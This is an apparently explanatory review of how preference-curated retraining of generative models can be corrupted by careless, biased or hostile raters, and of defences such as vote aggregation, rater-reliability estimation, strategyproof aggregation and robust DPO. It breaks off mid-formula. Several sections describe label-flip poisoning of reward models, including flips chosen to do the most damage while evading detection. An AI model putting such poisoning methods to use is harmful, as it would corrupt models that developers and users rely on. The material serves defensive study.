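# Defending preference-curated retraining against corrupted feedback

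## How curated retraining works and what corrupted feedback does to it

Curated retraining trains a generative model, a program that makes images, text or other content, over successive generations. Each generation trains only on outputs of the previous one that were selected by people or by a program trained to imitate their choices. What the selectors like takes up more of the training data, then more of the model's output, and so more of what the next selectors choose from.

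Careless, biased or hostile selectors steer the model in the same way, and their influence can grow from one generation to the next. Researchers have proposed combining the votes of many raters, grading the raters and discarding outliers, adding fixed real data to every generation, and inspecting the model between rounds. A remedy that works when a model trains once may still fail when training repeats, because each round starts from the result of the previous one.

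### One round of the loop

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) use image platforms as their example in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. A user of Midjourney, a text-to-image service, types a prompt, receives four images and asks for one of them in higher resolution. JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney pictures, includes only images chosen this way. A developer who trains on JourneyDB therefore trains on synthetic images, each of which a user chose over three others.

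Stripped of the platform, a round goes like this:

1. The current model generates K outputs at random. K is the number of candidates shown, four in Midjourney's case.
2. A rater looks at the K candidates and picks one.
3. The developer repeats this many times and gathers the picks into a training set.
4. The developer trains the next model to reproduce that training set, and the new model generates the next candidates.

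Raters are not perfectly consistent, so Ferbach and colleagues treat the pick as a chance event. They give every output x a reward r(x), a number for how much raters like it, and let the rater pick each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$:

$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so raters choose an output about 2.7 times as often as one whose reward is 1 lower.

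The rater can be a person or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict the reward from recorded human judgements. The LAION-Aesthetics image collections, for example, contain synthetic pictures that a reward model selected.

Now suppose that retraining is exact, so that the new model reproduces the distribution of the picked outputs perfectly. Write $p_t(x)$ for the probability that generation t produces x. One round then changes it by a factor:

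$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\, H_t(x)$$

Here $H_t(x)$ is K times the average chance that x wins against K − 1 random outputs of the same model. An output that wins its fair share, one time in K, has a factor of 1 and keeps its probability. No output can win more than every time, so the factor never exceeds K, and a small K limits how far a single round can move the model. As K grows, the competition averages out and the factor takes a much simpler form:

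$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\, \frac{e^{r(x)}}{E_t[e^{r}]}$$

where $E_t$ is the average over the outputs of generation t. Each round multiplies every output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$, and dividing by the average brings the total back to 1. Nobody shows a rater infinitely many candidates, but this version makes the long run easy to calculate.

### What the loop does when the raters are honest

Repeating the large-K step t times multiplies the original probabilities by $e^{t\,r(x)}$, so preferences compound. If one output's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 after one round and about 22,000 after ten. Ferbach and colleagues connect this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for fitting models to human preferences, which maximises reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. After t rounds,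 the loop reaches the distribution that RLHF would reach with a penalty of strength 1/t, so each extra round has the same effect as weakening that penalty.

Their main result for a loop without real data holds for any K of at least 2. Let $r_*$ be the highest reward within the starting model's reach. Then

$$E_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; E_t[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

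In the large-K case, the new average of $e^r$ is $E_t[e^{2r}]/E_t[e^r]$, which exceeds the old average by exactly $\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]/E_t[e^r]$. The average therefore rises as long as some outputs are better liked than others. Over repeated rounds of retraining, it approaches its maximum and the variance approaches zero. If the starting model gives the best-liked outputs positive probability, the process converges to the starting model restricted to those outputs.

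They illustrated this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and the selection rule kept 2,500. When the reward was proportional to a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it assigned, so it was not designed to favour any class. The class proportions still drifted apart, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others and each round amplified the resulting imbalance.

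The result assumes a single model and one fixed set of user preferences. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that when several models train on each other's outputs, even honest curation can lower a model's alignment with its users. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a loop in which the outputs gradually change what users prefer, so even genuine preferences are not a fixed target. Most work on corrupted feedback does not address either complication.

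### Adding raters who want something else

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, drop the assumption that a single reward guides all the picks. In their scenario, a company competes with another platform for the same customers, knows those customers' tastes from its own data, and pays people to pick badly on the competitor's site. These people can use the ordinary feedback buttons and need no access to the competitor's systems.

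In the model, a fraction φ of the raters, the malicious share, chooses by a different reward $\tilde r(x)$, and the rest choose by the genuine users' reward r(x). For very large K the update becomes a weighted average of two updates:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\varphi)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{E_t[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{E_t[e^{\tilde r}]}\right]$$

What happens to the genuine reward depends, Wei and Zhang argue, on the covariance between $e^{r}$ and $e^{\tilde r}$ over the model's current outputs. The covariance is positive if the outputs that genuine users like more than average tend to be the ones the malicious raters favour too. It is negative if the two groups pull apart. For very large K a little algebra on the update gives the relation exactly:

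$$E_{t+1}[e^{r}] - E_t[e^{r}] = (1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{E_t[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t[e^{r}, e^{\tilde r}]}{E_t[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The first term is the progress honest raters make, scaled by their share, and is never negative. The second term is the malicious raters' contribution and has the same sign as the covariance. When the covariance is positive, both terms increase the genuine reward, and Wei and Zhang call the loop robust. When it is negative, the terms oppose each other and Wei and Zhang's guarantee no longer holds. The reward may then oscillate or drift away from its maximum, though it may also keep rising if the first term is larger. Wei and Zhang find that mixing in real data does not by itself restore the guarantee.

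### The attack experiments

Wei and Zhang also ran the loop with simulated users. Their simulated CIFAR-10 user rewarded each image according to which of the ten classes it belonged to, from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks, and a pretrained classifier determined the class. In each round, a diffusion model (a common type of image generator) produced 50,000 images, and a reward model selected 25,000 of them for the next round of training.

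The reward model learned from preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs and a label for the preferred one. For the attacked runs, Wei and Zhang reversed the labels of 20% of the pairs, a change called a label flip, before the reward model was trained on them. In some runs they chose the pairs at random, and in others an algorithm chose the pairs whose reversal would do the most damage while keeping the corrupted reward model close enough to the uncorrupted one to avoid detection.

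Flipping 20% of the labels differs from setting the malicious share to 20% in the formula. In the formula, honest raters still make their own picks, whereas in the experiment a reward model trained on the partly flipped labels makes every pick. Any effect the flips have on that model therefore influences the selection of every image that enters the next generation. This arrangement is more fragile, but also more realistic for any developer who cannot afford human raters for every pick.

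With clean labels, the model produced more and more airplanes and the average reward rose steadily. When the attacker chose which labels to flip, the model produced mostly horses and ships, which were near the bottom of the users' ranking, and the average reward fell round after round. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the attack likewise moved the output towards the forty least-liked classes and the reward kept declining. The pictures stayed recognisable throughout, so a developer who monitored only image quality would have seen little wrong.

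Wei and Zhang compared several ways of choosing which labels to flip over a single round. The average reward after that round was 6.36 with clean labels and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the five attacks. A model that produced all ten classes equally often would average 5.5, so one attacked round did little more than cancel the progress that a clean round would have made. The collapse towards the disliked classes came from repeated attacked rounds, so a single-round experiment would not have shown it.

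Random flips were much milder. In the main CIFAR-10 run, the reward rose slightly at first and then fluctuated, and the model still made a fair number of airplanes and automobiles. In one of two further runs, the reward kept climbing in the later rounds, and in the other it fell gradually from the start. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the damage, since a fifth of the labels were wrong in all of these runs, but the outcomes ranged from partial alignment with the users to a model that mostly made what they liked least.

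The experiments are small and use artificial preferences, and Wei and Zhang concede that a real attacker would not know in advance how many flips would get through. Their theory is about the mean of $e^r$, but their charts show the mean of $r$, and the two may not move together. Still, the attacks ran inside a retraining loop, which makes them more relevant here than the larger literature on poisoning a model that is trained once.

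### A case with two outputs

A toy case shows how much corruption the loop can withstand. Its numbers follow arithmetically from the update rule and do not come from any of the papers.

In a simple example, the model can produce only two outputs, A and B. Honest raters give A a weight $e^r$ of 3 and B a weight of 1, and malicious raters reverse these weights. With only honest raters and very large K, the odds of A triple every round, so a model that starts at 50% A goes to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. With K = 2, the first round reaches only 62.5%.

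Now let a fraction φ of the raters be malicious, and consider a model that already produces almost nothing but A. Does a rare B die out or spread? When B does turn up, it stands among K − 1 copies of A. An honest rater picks it with probability 1/(3K − 2) and a malicious rater with probability 3/(K + 2). B spreads if the average of these two, weighted by the raters' shares, exceeds its fair share of 1/K. That happens once φ passes

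$$\varphi = \frac{K+2}{4K}$$

which is 50% for K = 2, 37.5% for K = 4 and 25% for very large K. More candidates make the all-A state easier to overturn. The reason is that a malicious rater picks the rare B at 1.5 times its fair share when K = 2 but at nearly 3 times its fair share when K is very large. The honest raters' resistance grows much less: they pick B at a half of its fair share when K = 2 and at about a third when K is very large.

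Beyond the threshold, A's share falls gradually as φ rises. For very large K and φ between 25% and 75%, it settles at 1.5 − 2φ. The table gives A's long-run share for a model that initially produces both outputs.

| Malicious share φ | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 40% | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| 45% | 100% | 69% | 60% |
| 50% | stays at its starting value | 50% | 50% |
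| 60% | 0% | 10% | 30% |

With two candidates, the loop behaves like a majority vote, and the model eventually produces only what the larger group of raters prefers. With many candidates, malicious raters start to reduce A's share while they are still a minority, but each extra percentage point of malicious raters lowers it by only two points. The table also doesn't show how slowly the damage can build. At φ = 60% and very large K, a model that starts at 50% A drops to 45% after one round and loses the remaining 15 points in later rounds.

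The example also shows that positive covariance, though sufficient for the reward to rise, is not necessary. The two groups have exactly opposite tastes, so the correlation between $e^r$ and $e^{\tilde r}$ is −1 whenever the model produces both outputs. Wei and Zhang's condition therefore fails in every round and at every malicious share. Yet below the threshold the loop still converges to A, the genuine users' favourite. A defence could therefore work despite negative covariance by keeping φ low enough.

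The outcome also depends on how strongly each group prefers its favourite. If both groups weighted their favourite 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, the threshold for very large K would fall from 25% to 10%. As the weights grow more extreme, A's long-run share approaches the honest raters' share of the votes.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, arrive at much the same mathematics by studying whether the loop can preserve the tastes of two groups that share the curation, when those tastes are different but legitimate. For very large K, they prove that the loop can settle at a mixture, and that this mixture is closer to the groups' own shares the less each group likes the other's favourites. On CIFAR-10, they measured the spread of the output over the classes by its entropy, which is 0 for a single class and about 2.3 for ten equal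 ones. With a minority of 30% or less, the entropy ended at 0.11 or below, so the minority had left almost no trace. It rose to 0.79 with a minority of 40% and to 1.10 with an even split. The pattern is qualitatively the same as in the toy case, where small minorities vanish and large ones persist.

Falahati and colleagues count the minority's survival as a gain for pluralism, but if the minority are attackers, the same equation describes a partly successful attack. The update contains only rewards and shares, so any defence that suppresses minority picks needs some other way to decide whose preferences should count.

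### Carelessness, shared bias and coordinated attack

"Corrupted feedback" covers several problems that call for different treatment, and a defence against one of them can be useless against another.

Random error does the least harm. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds a random term to the reward each time a rater judges a candidate, to represent raters' passing moods and differences in taste. If this noise has the same distribution for every output, it multiplies all the average weights by the same constant, which cancels out of the update for very large K. Raters who pick blindly do no more harm. Their reward is constant, so its covariance with the genuine reward is zero, and they slow the loop without changing its direction. In the two-output case, the all-A state stays stable with any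 proportion of blind raters below 100%, whereas 26% hostile raters can destabilize it when K is very large. Wei and Zhang's random flips were slightly more harmful, presumably because the errors reached the loop through a reward model trained on a finite set of pairs.

Shared bias is different because the errors point the same way. Ferbach and colleagues mention the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset, whose human ratings trained the reward model behind LAION-Aesthetics. According to its documentation, the raters came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Nobody was attacking the dataset, but hiring more raters from the same pool would only reproduce its slant more precisely, and a retraining loop would amplify it.

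Retraining on feedback with a mild shared bias can also appear to succeed at first. Suppose outputs A, B and C have genuine weights of 4, 3 and 1, but every rater weights them 3, 4 and 1. Genuine users and raters agree that C is worst and disagree only about whether A or B is best. If the outputs start with equal shares and K is very large, the average genuine weight rises from 2.67 to 3.13 in the first round and 3.27 in the second. It stays there through the third, then declines towards 3 as B displaces the other outputs. The covariance between genuine and rater weights is positive in the early rounds because most of the variation lies between C and the other two. Once C has nearly gone, the disagreement over A and B makes the covariance negative. So checking Wei and Zhang's condition at the start does not establish that it holds in later rounds.

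In a coordinated attack, the attackers choose $\tilde r$, or the labels to flip, based on the genuine reward, and can choose again each round as the model changes. In Wei and Zhang's experiments, chosen flips reliably lowered the reward, while the same number of random flips had mixed effects. A defence that just assumes a low error rate therefore covers only part of the problem, because the attacker decides where the errors occur.

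### What a defence has to achieve

The first test is whether the model still moves towards the genuine users' preferences during the corruption. In the notation above, the average of $e^r$ under the genuine reward should keep rising, or at least end higher than it began. A developer who stopped retraining or ignored the raters would block attackers but fail this test, because honest users could no longer influence the model either.

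The second test is whether a small corruption has only a small effect. A plain loop fails even this seemingly weaker test. Zhao and colleagues prove that without reference data (fixed, trusted data in every generation), the long-run result is unstable under bounded changes to the reward. Reference data can restore stability under certain conditions. Their paper measures the effect by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

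The instability is easiest to see with an exact tie. If raters like A and B equally and the model produces each half the time, retraining on honest feedback never changes those shares. Now suppose someone raises A's apparent reward by 0.01, which a survey of raters would be unlikely to detect. With very large K, the odds of A grow by about 1% per round. A's share rises by a quarter of a percentage point after one round and reaches 73% after a hundred. In the limit, A makes up all of the output, a total variation distance of 0.5 from the honest result. Halving the increase in reward would double the time but lead to the same limit. Genuine users like both outputs equally, so they lose no reward and the loop passes the first test, even though an outsider determines which output they see.

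A choice of K that does better on one test can also do worse on the other. In the two-output case, showing only two candidates lets the users' favourite win with up to half of the raters malicious, and no larger K does as well on this first test. But with two candidates, raising the malicious share from 49% to 51% switches the model's long-run output from only A to only B. With many candidates, the same increase lowers A's long-run share from 52% to 48%.

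## Combining several raters' votes

In the loop described above, one rater's pick decides each item in the training set, so a single malicious rater can spoil an item. A developer can instead have several people judge the same outputs and keep whatever they jointly prefer. Most of the theory on combining votes comes from crowdsourcing, in which a company pays many online workers to label data. Crowdsourcing researchers usually want one correct label per item and do not repeatedly retrain a model on the result, so their findings cover a single batch of votes. The two-output model gives some idea of what repeated rounds would add.

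### Majority vote

Take the two-output model with K = 2. A vote matters only when the pair contains one A and one B. An honest rater then picks A 75% of the time and a malicious rater 25%. If 30% of raters are malicious, a random rater favours A with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%. When n raters vote independently (n odd) and each favours A with probability q, the majority favours A with probability

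$$\sum_{j > n/2} \binom{n}{j} q^{j} (1-q)^{n-j}$$

The table applies this to a model that starts with equal shares of A and B.

| Who votes on each pair | A wins a mixed pair | Rounds until A exceeds 90% | Votes per training item over those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, 30% malicious | 60% | 11 | 11 |
| Five raters, 30% malicious | 68% | 6 | 30 |
| Fifteen raters, 30% malicious | 79% | 4 | 60 |
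| One honest rater | 75% | 4 | 4 |

Fifteen suspect raters do slightly better than one rater known to be honest, but they require fifteen times as many votes. Aggregation is an inefficient use of votes here because the plain loop already pools them. A 60% edge on thousands of pairs shifts the model reliably, and later rounds compound the shift. Majority voting makes sense mainly when a round of training is expensive compared with the votes.

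Majority voting also doesn't change where the loop ends up. A majority is more likely than not to favour A exactly when a single vote is, so for K = 2 the loop still turns against A once the malicious share passes 50%. Above that share, adding voters makes the outcome worse. With 60% malicious raters, a single vote favours A 45% of the time, and a majority of fifteen does so only 35% of the time. After five rounds from an even start, A has 38% of the output with single votes and 16% with majorities of fifteen.

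Majority voting also suppresses the preferences of honest minorities. The 30% who prefer B may be ordinary users with different tastes. After five rounds, B still makes up 26% of the output with single votes, but only 3% with majority votes of fifteen raters.

These results assume that raters are randomly assigned and vote independently, and that malicious raters are as inconsistent as honest ones. An attacker would not keep to these assumptions. If malicious raters always pick B, for example, the malicious share above which a majority is more likely to favour B drops from 50% to 33%. At a malicious share of 30%, a majority of fifteen raters then favours A only 58% of the time.

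Random assignment is a large part of the defence, because attackers do even more damage when they can choose where to vote. Thirty percent of the votes averages 4.5 per pair, but eight votes are enough to decide a pair, so the attackers can concentrate on 56% of the pairs and win them all. Even if honest raters cast all the votes on the remaining pairs, A wins only 43% of mixed pairs overall.

With more than two candidates, similar ones can split the vote, as in elections. Suppose raters see three A's and one B, with the original 3-to-1 weights, and 40% of the raters are malicious. B receives 26% of the votes and each A slightly under 25%. If very many raters vote and the developer keeps the candidate with the most votes, B wins nearly every such set, although 74% of the votes went to A's. The long-run share of A falls to 62%, compared with 90% when a single random rater makes each pick.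 A developer who wants several votes per item should therefore collect them on pairs or count near-duplicates together.

### The median of scores

Some systems collect scores instead of picks. For the scores 8, 8, 7, 7 and 1, the mean is 6.2 and the median, the middle score, is 7. Lowering the 1 would reduce the mean further but leave the median at 7. If fewer than half of the scores are malicious, the median stays within the range of the honest scores. For votes coded as 0 or 1, the median equals the majority vote.

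Staying within the honest range is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a share φ of raters gives an output the lowest possible score. The median of all the scores then sits at the honest score that has a fraction

$$\frac{0.5-\varphi}{1-\varphi}$$

of the honest scores below it. With 30% malicious raters that is the 29th percentile of honest opinion, and with 40% the 17th. Where honest raters agree closely, the shift costs almost nothing. On a picture that some love and others find dull, it costs a lot, so the attack falls hardest on unusual outputs. Adding more raters from the same pool does not remove this shift, and in a retraining loop it would return in every round.

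Comparing outputs by their median ratings also requires raters to use the same scale. If lenient raters judge one output and strict raters judge another, the medians reflect the raters as much as the outputs.

### Estimating each rater's error rate

Majority voting gives every rater the same weight. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates the raters' error rates and the true labels together, without an answer key. It starts with the majority label for each item. It then measures how often each rater agrees with the current labels, recalculates the labels with more weight on the accurate raters, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

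In the simplest version, the one-coin model, each rater has a single probability p of being right. The best weight for that rater's vote is then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right 75% of the time gets a weight of 1.1, and one who guesses gets 0. A rater who is right 25% of the time gets −1.1, so the method reverses their vote, and consistent sabotage becomes useful information once someone has identified it. In the two-output model, with the raters' accuracies known, weighting fifteen votes this way would identify A in 98% of mixed pairs despite the 30% malicious share, compared with 79% for the unweighted majority.

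According to *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (2019), the one-coin model requires that workers err independently given the true label, and that each worker's accuracy stays the same over time and across tasks. Preference data don't fit these conditions well. Under the choice rule in the loop, a rater is nearly always "right" about a pair with very different rewards, but right only about half the time when the rewards are similar. As retraining makes the outputs more alike, every rater's apparent accuracy drifts towards 50%.

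More elaborate versions give each rater a separate error rate for every combination of true and reported label. With two labels, this takes two numbers per rater, which is enough to detect someone who tends to click the left-hand picture. The extra flexibility requires more data. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) states that the general model often overfits small datasets, and *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) shows that the one-coin model works under a much milder requirement on the number of items.

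The method also has a second solution that fits the recorded votes exactly as well, in which every true label is reversed and every accuracy p is replaced by 1 − p. Choosing the right one requires an outside assumption, usually that most raters do better than chance. In the two-output model, with 60% malicious raters and plenty of votes from every rater, the method would choose the wrong solution, treat the honest raters as malicious and reverse their votes. A would then win only about 2% of mixed pairs, compared with 35% under an ordinary majority of fifteen.

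Dawid and Skene's method counts an honest minority's votes towards the other option even when it works as intended. It suits questions that have a right answer, and it records a difference of taste as an error. It would count the votes of the 30% of users who like B towards A, and B would fall below 1% of the output within three rounds.

Simulations give a rough idea of how the methods perform below the breaking point. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated a pool of 40 normal workers, 5 experts and 0 to 40 adversaries. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until adversaries made up around 35% of the pool, although their results varied increasingly between runs. A weighted majority vote did worst and fell below the plain majority vote at around 30%, so badly estimated weights can be worse than none. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) simulated 100 workers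 and 1,000 yes-or-no tasks. Majority voting lost accuracy steadily as the share of adversaries rose towards 50%. When each worker labelled only 2 or 10 items, the Dawid–Skene method performed almost at chance, while a variant that estimates error rates for groups of similar workers stayed accurate.

Collusion violates the independence assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) applies the Dawid–Skene model only to honest annotators and lets adversaries behave in any way, including colluding. Competing methods tolerate adversaries making up as many as half of the annotators. This method can in principle work with only as many honest annotators as the square of the number of labels, which is four for preference pairs. The number of adversaries it can tolerate depends on what further information is available, and it assumes that adversaries look only at the items, not at honest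 annotators' answers.

### When reliable raters are a minority

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) does not assume that most raters are honest. Its setting is close to curated retraining, with a manager who wants to keep the best fraction β of a collection of items produced by a crowd. The unreliable raters may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The manager has no answer key but personally rates a few randomly chosen items.

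Those few ratings are indispensable because, if reliable raters are a minority, attackers can form a second group that is equally large and equally consistent, but with the items shuffled. The crowd's ratings alone can't show which group is reliable, so identifying it requires information from outside the crowd.

The method relies on the reliable raters ranking the items in roughly the same way, so that they form one large cluster. If they make up 40% of the pool, at most two separate clusters can be that large, and the manager can check each against the personal ratings. Finding the clusters is the hard part, because two raters will almost never have rated the same item. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore arrange all the ratings in a table of raters by items and search for a filled-in version with a simple structure (technically, a low nuclear norm). This lets them link raters through chains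 of shared items.

They also limit every rater to nominating the same fraction β of items. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top scores to half the collection would outweigh an honest rater who gave them to a tenth.

Suppose there are as many raters as items and quality runs from 0 to 1. Write 1 − φ for the reliable share, which counts every unreliable rater as malicious. With probability at least 99%, the method finds a set of the required size whose average quality is at most ε below that of the truly best set, provided that the numbers of ratings are at least of the order of

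$$\text{per rater: } \frac{1}{\beta(1-\varphi)^3\varepsilon^4} \qquad \text{by the manager: } \frac{\log\frac{1}{(1-\varphi)\beta\varepsilon}}{\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Once the crowd is large enough for the formula to apply, neither the work per person nor the manager's work grows with the size of the crowd or the collection, even with a million people.

Suppose a quarter of the items are kept, 40% of raters are reliable, and a loss of 0.1 is acceptable. With all unknown constants set to 1, the formulas give about 1,800 ratings by the manager and 625,000 by each rater. Halving the acceptable loss multiplies each rater's workload by sixteen. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their requirement for raters is probably not the best possible, and the improved formula they tentatively hope for would reduce 625,000 to about 370. The manager's requirement is already close to the minimum, at least when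 the reliable share is no larger than β. The theorem is best read as proof that curation with a reliable minority is possible, and the manager's column as a realistic estimate of how many ratings the developer would have to provide.

The reliable raters must still make independent errors on randomly assigned items, and when the manager considers one item clearly better than another, their expected ratings must rank the two items the same way. They may be harsher or more lenient than the manager. They may also be quite noisy, but this weakens the guarantee. If they match a yes-or-no judgement by the manager only three times in five, the guaranteed limit on the loss grows from ε to 6ε.

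The guarantee covers one fixed collection, but in a retraining loop the manager would have to rate fresh outputs in every generation. Early on, when the best quarter of the outputs is much better than the average, the kept items are still better than average after a loss of ε. Once the outputs have become alike and the gap is smaller than ε, the theorem does not rule out that the kept items are slightly worse than average, or that such losses add up over the rounds.

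The manager's own taste becomes the standard, and if users want something else, the method will faithfully exclude them.

### Raters who misreport to get their way

Raters can distort the result without being hostile. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about the final model and misreport their preferences to pull it towards what they want. An aggregation method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

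Methods that add up the raters' rewards fail this test, as an example from the paper shows. Every output has two features. Rater 1 values only the first, and rater 2 only the second. Output a scores ½ on both features, and output b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. With honest reports, a has a total value of 1 and b of ¾, so the model produces a. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the apparent total for a drops to ½ and the model switches to b. Rater 1's benefit then rises from ½ to ¾, while rater 2's falls from ½ to 0. For one existing method, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single such rater among many can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

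Full strategyproofness greatly reduces the benefit a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues translate the problem into an election and apply a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, which shows that the only strategyproof voting rules are those that always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. So with m raters, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/m of the best attainable average benefit. With fifteen raters that is under 7%, and more data does not raise this limit.

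They escape by assuming more and demanding less. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of d known features, and the model must be able to adjust every feature independently of the others. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows:

1. Fit a separate reward to each rater's preference pairs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights under which that rater's choices are most probable.)
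2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the data leave plausible.
3. For every feature, take the median of the raters' weights, and do so for all plausible combinations.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The median takes away the reward for exaggerating. A rater who already sits above the median weight on a feature cannot raise it by claiming to care even more. With n labelled pairs per rater, the most that misreporting can gain shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. If raters are truthful, the shortfall from the best average benefit is at most of the order of

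$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + m\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

These terms leave out logarithms, constants and a factor for how well the pairs cover the possible outputs. The first term arises because a median differs from an average, and it disappears if all raters share the same reward. More raters shrink it but increase the second term. With ten features, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes 1,000 raters, and reducing the second to 0.1 then takes a billion pairs from each of them. The method may do far better than these upper limits, but they offer no practical assurance at the scale of a real platform.

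A deeper limitation for corrupted feedback is that strategyproofness only removes the benefit of lying about one's preferences. A saboteur paid by a competitor to ruin the model prefers the opposite of what users want, and can report that truthfully. The method measures success by the average benefit to all raters, including saboteurs, so it curbs exaggeration but doesn't reduce the saboteurs' share of the vote. A per-feature median does stop a hostile minority from moving a weight outside the range of honest raters' weights, though the minority can still shift its percentile within that range by the same amount as for scores.

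The analysis also covers only one round of training on a fixed set of pairs, so it does not address a rater who accepts a worse result now in order to steer later generations. The limit on misreporting depends on each rater's pairs covering all the models that might result. A loop that narrows its output each round would erode that coverage unless the developer adds more varied pairs.

### Votes that never overlap

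Majority voting, medians of scores and the Dawid–Skene method all need several people to judge the same outputs. On a public image platform this hardly ever happens. Only the user who typed the prompt sees the candidates, so there are no other votes to combine with theirs.

The platform can collect several votes on the same output by showing stored outputs to more users or to paid workers. Wei and Zhang kept 25,000 images per round, so fifteen votes on each would take 375,000 votes per round, while ordinary use supplies one vote per image for free. The extra voters also know less than the original user about what the prompt was meant to produce.

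Repeat votes are easy to collect when the judge is a language model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes how another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged every pair of answers for the helpfulness reward model's training data four times, in random order. The developers averaged the four scores and kept only pairs whose answers differed by more than 1 point. This cancels much of the random error and any habit of favouring the first answer. But all four votes come from the same judge, which is likely to repeat its other errors each time.

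Steinhardt and colleagues' method needs less overlap than the older methods and works even when two raters have no item in common. However, each item still needs many ratings, and the manager must assign the items at random. Neither condition holds when users judge only the pictures they asked for. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs needs no shared items because it fits a separate reward to each rater, but this requires every user to supply enough pairs, which casual users won't do.

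Raters' votes can also be pooled through a shared reward model. If one user prefers a sharp picture of a dog to a blurred one and another does the same with pictures of a bridge, a model trained on both votes can learn that people like sharpness. Votes on different outputs then support or contradict each other through the features the outputs share. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues' framework, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a shared reward model together with a trust value for each rater. It judges raters by their agreement with the pooled reward, even if they rated different items. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies the Dawid–Skene idea to language models by estimating the annotators' reliability and the hidden true labels. It then gives labels on which annotators agree more influence in training.

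Consensus can also come from reward models instead of raters. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models that filter each other's noisy preference pairs. With 40% noise in the labels, this improved the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 9.94 points. The filtering can catch random errors because the two models are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Labels that an attacker has reversed in a consistent pattern are harder to catch, since both models could learn the pattern and fail to filter them out.

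Pooling votes in a reward model removes the protection of voting on each item separately. A false vote then changes the model's estimate for every similar output, as the label flips did in Wei and Zhang's experiments.

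## Training on preference pairs when some labels are flipped

A shared model also lets the developer control how strongly each vote counts, and some defences do this by changing the training objective. These defences don't need repeated votes or the raters' identities, so a platform could apply them to the single clicks it already collects. The studies in this section all train once on a fixed set of pairs, so their results apply to one round of curated retraining.

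### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model of the kind Wei and Zhang used. It trains the generative model directly on preference pairs. It starts from a reference model, which in a retraining loop would be the current generation. For each pair, it compares how much the new model favours the preferred output $x_w$ over the rejected output $x_l$ with how much the reference model did. The loss for one pair is

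$$L(x_w, x_l) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(x_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w)} - \log\frac{p(x_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ converts the comparison into the probability that the new model assigns to the recorded label. Training lowers the loss by making the recorded labels more probable. In this section, β is the strength of the penalty for differing from the reference model.

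With plenty of honest pairs and a flexible enough model, DPO gives probabilities proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. For β = 1 this is the curated update for very large K, so a round of DPO can replace a round of picking. In the two-output model, that round triples the odds of A. If someone flips 30% of the labels at random, A wins 60% of the recorded comparisons instead of 75%, and its odds grow only 1.5-fold.

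### Correcting for random flips at a known rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability f of being wrong, independently of the others, and that the developer knows f. For f below one half, they replace the loss of each pair with

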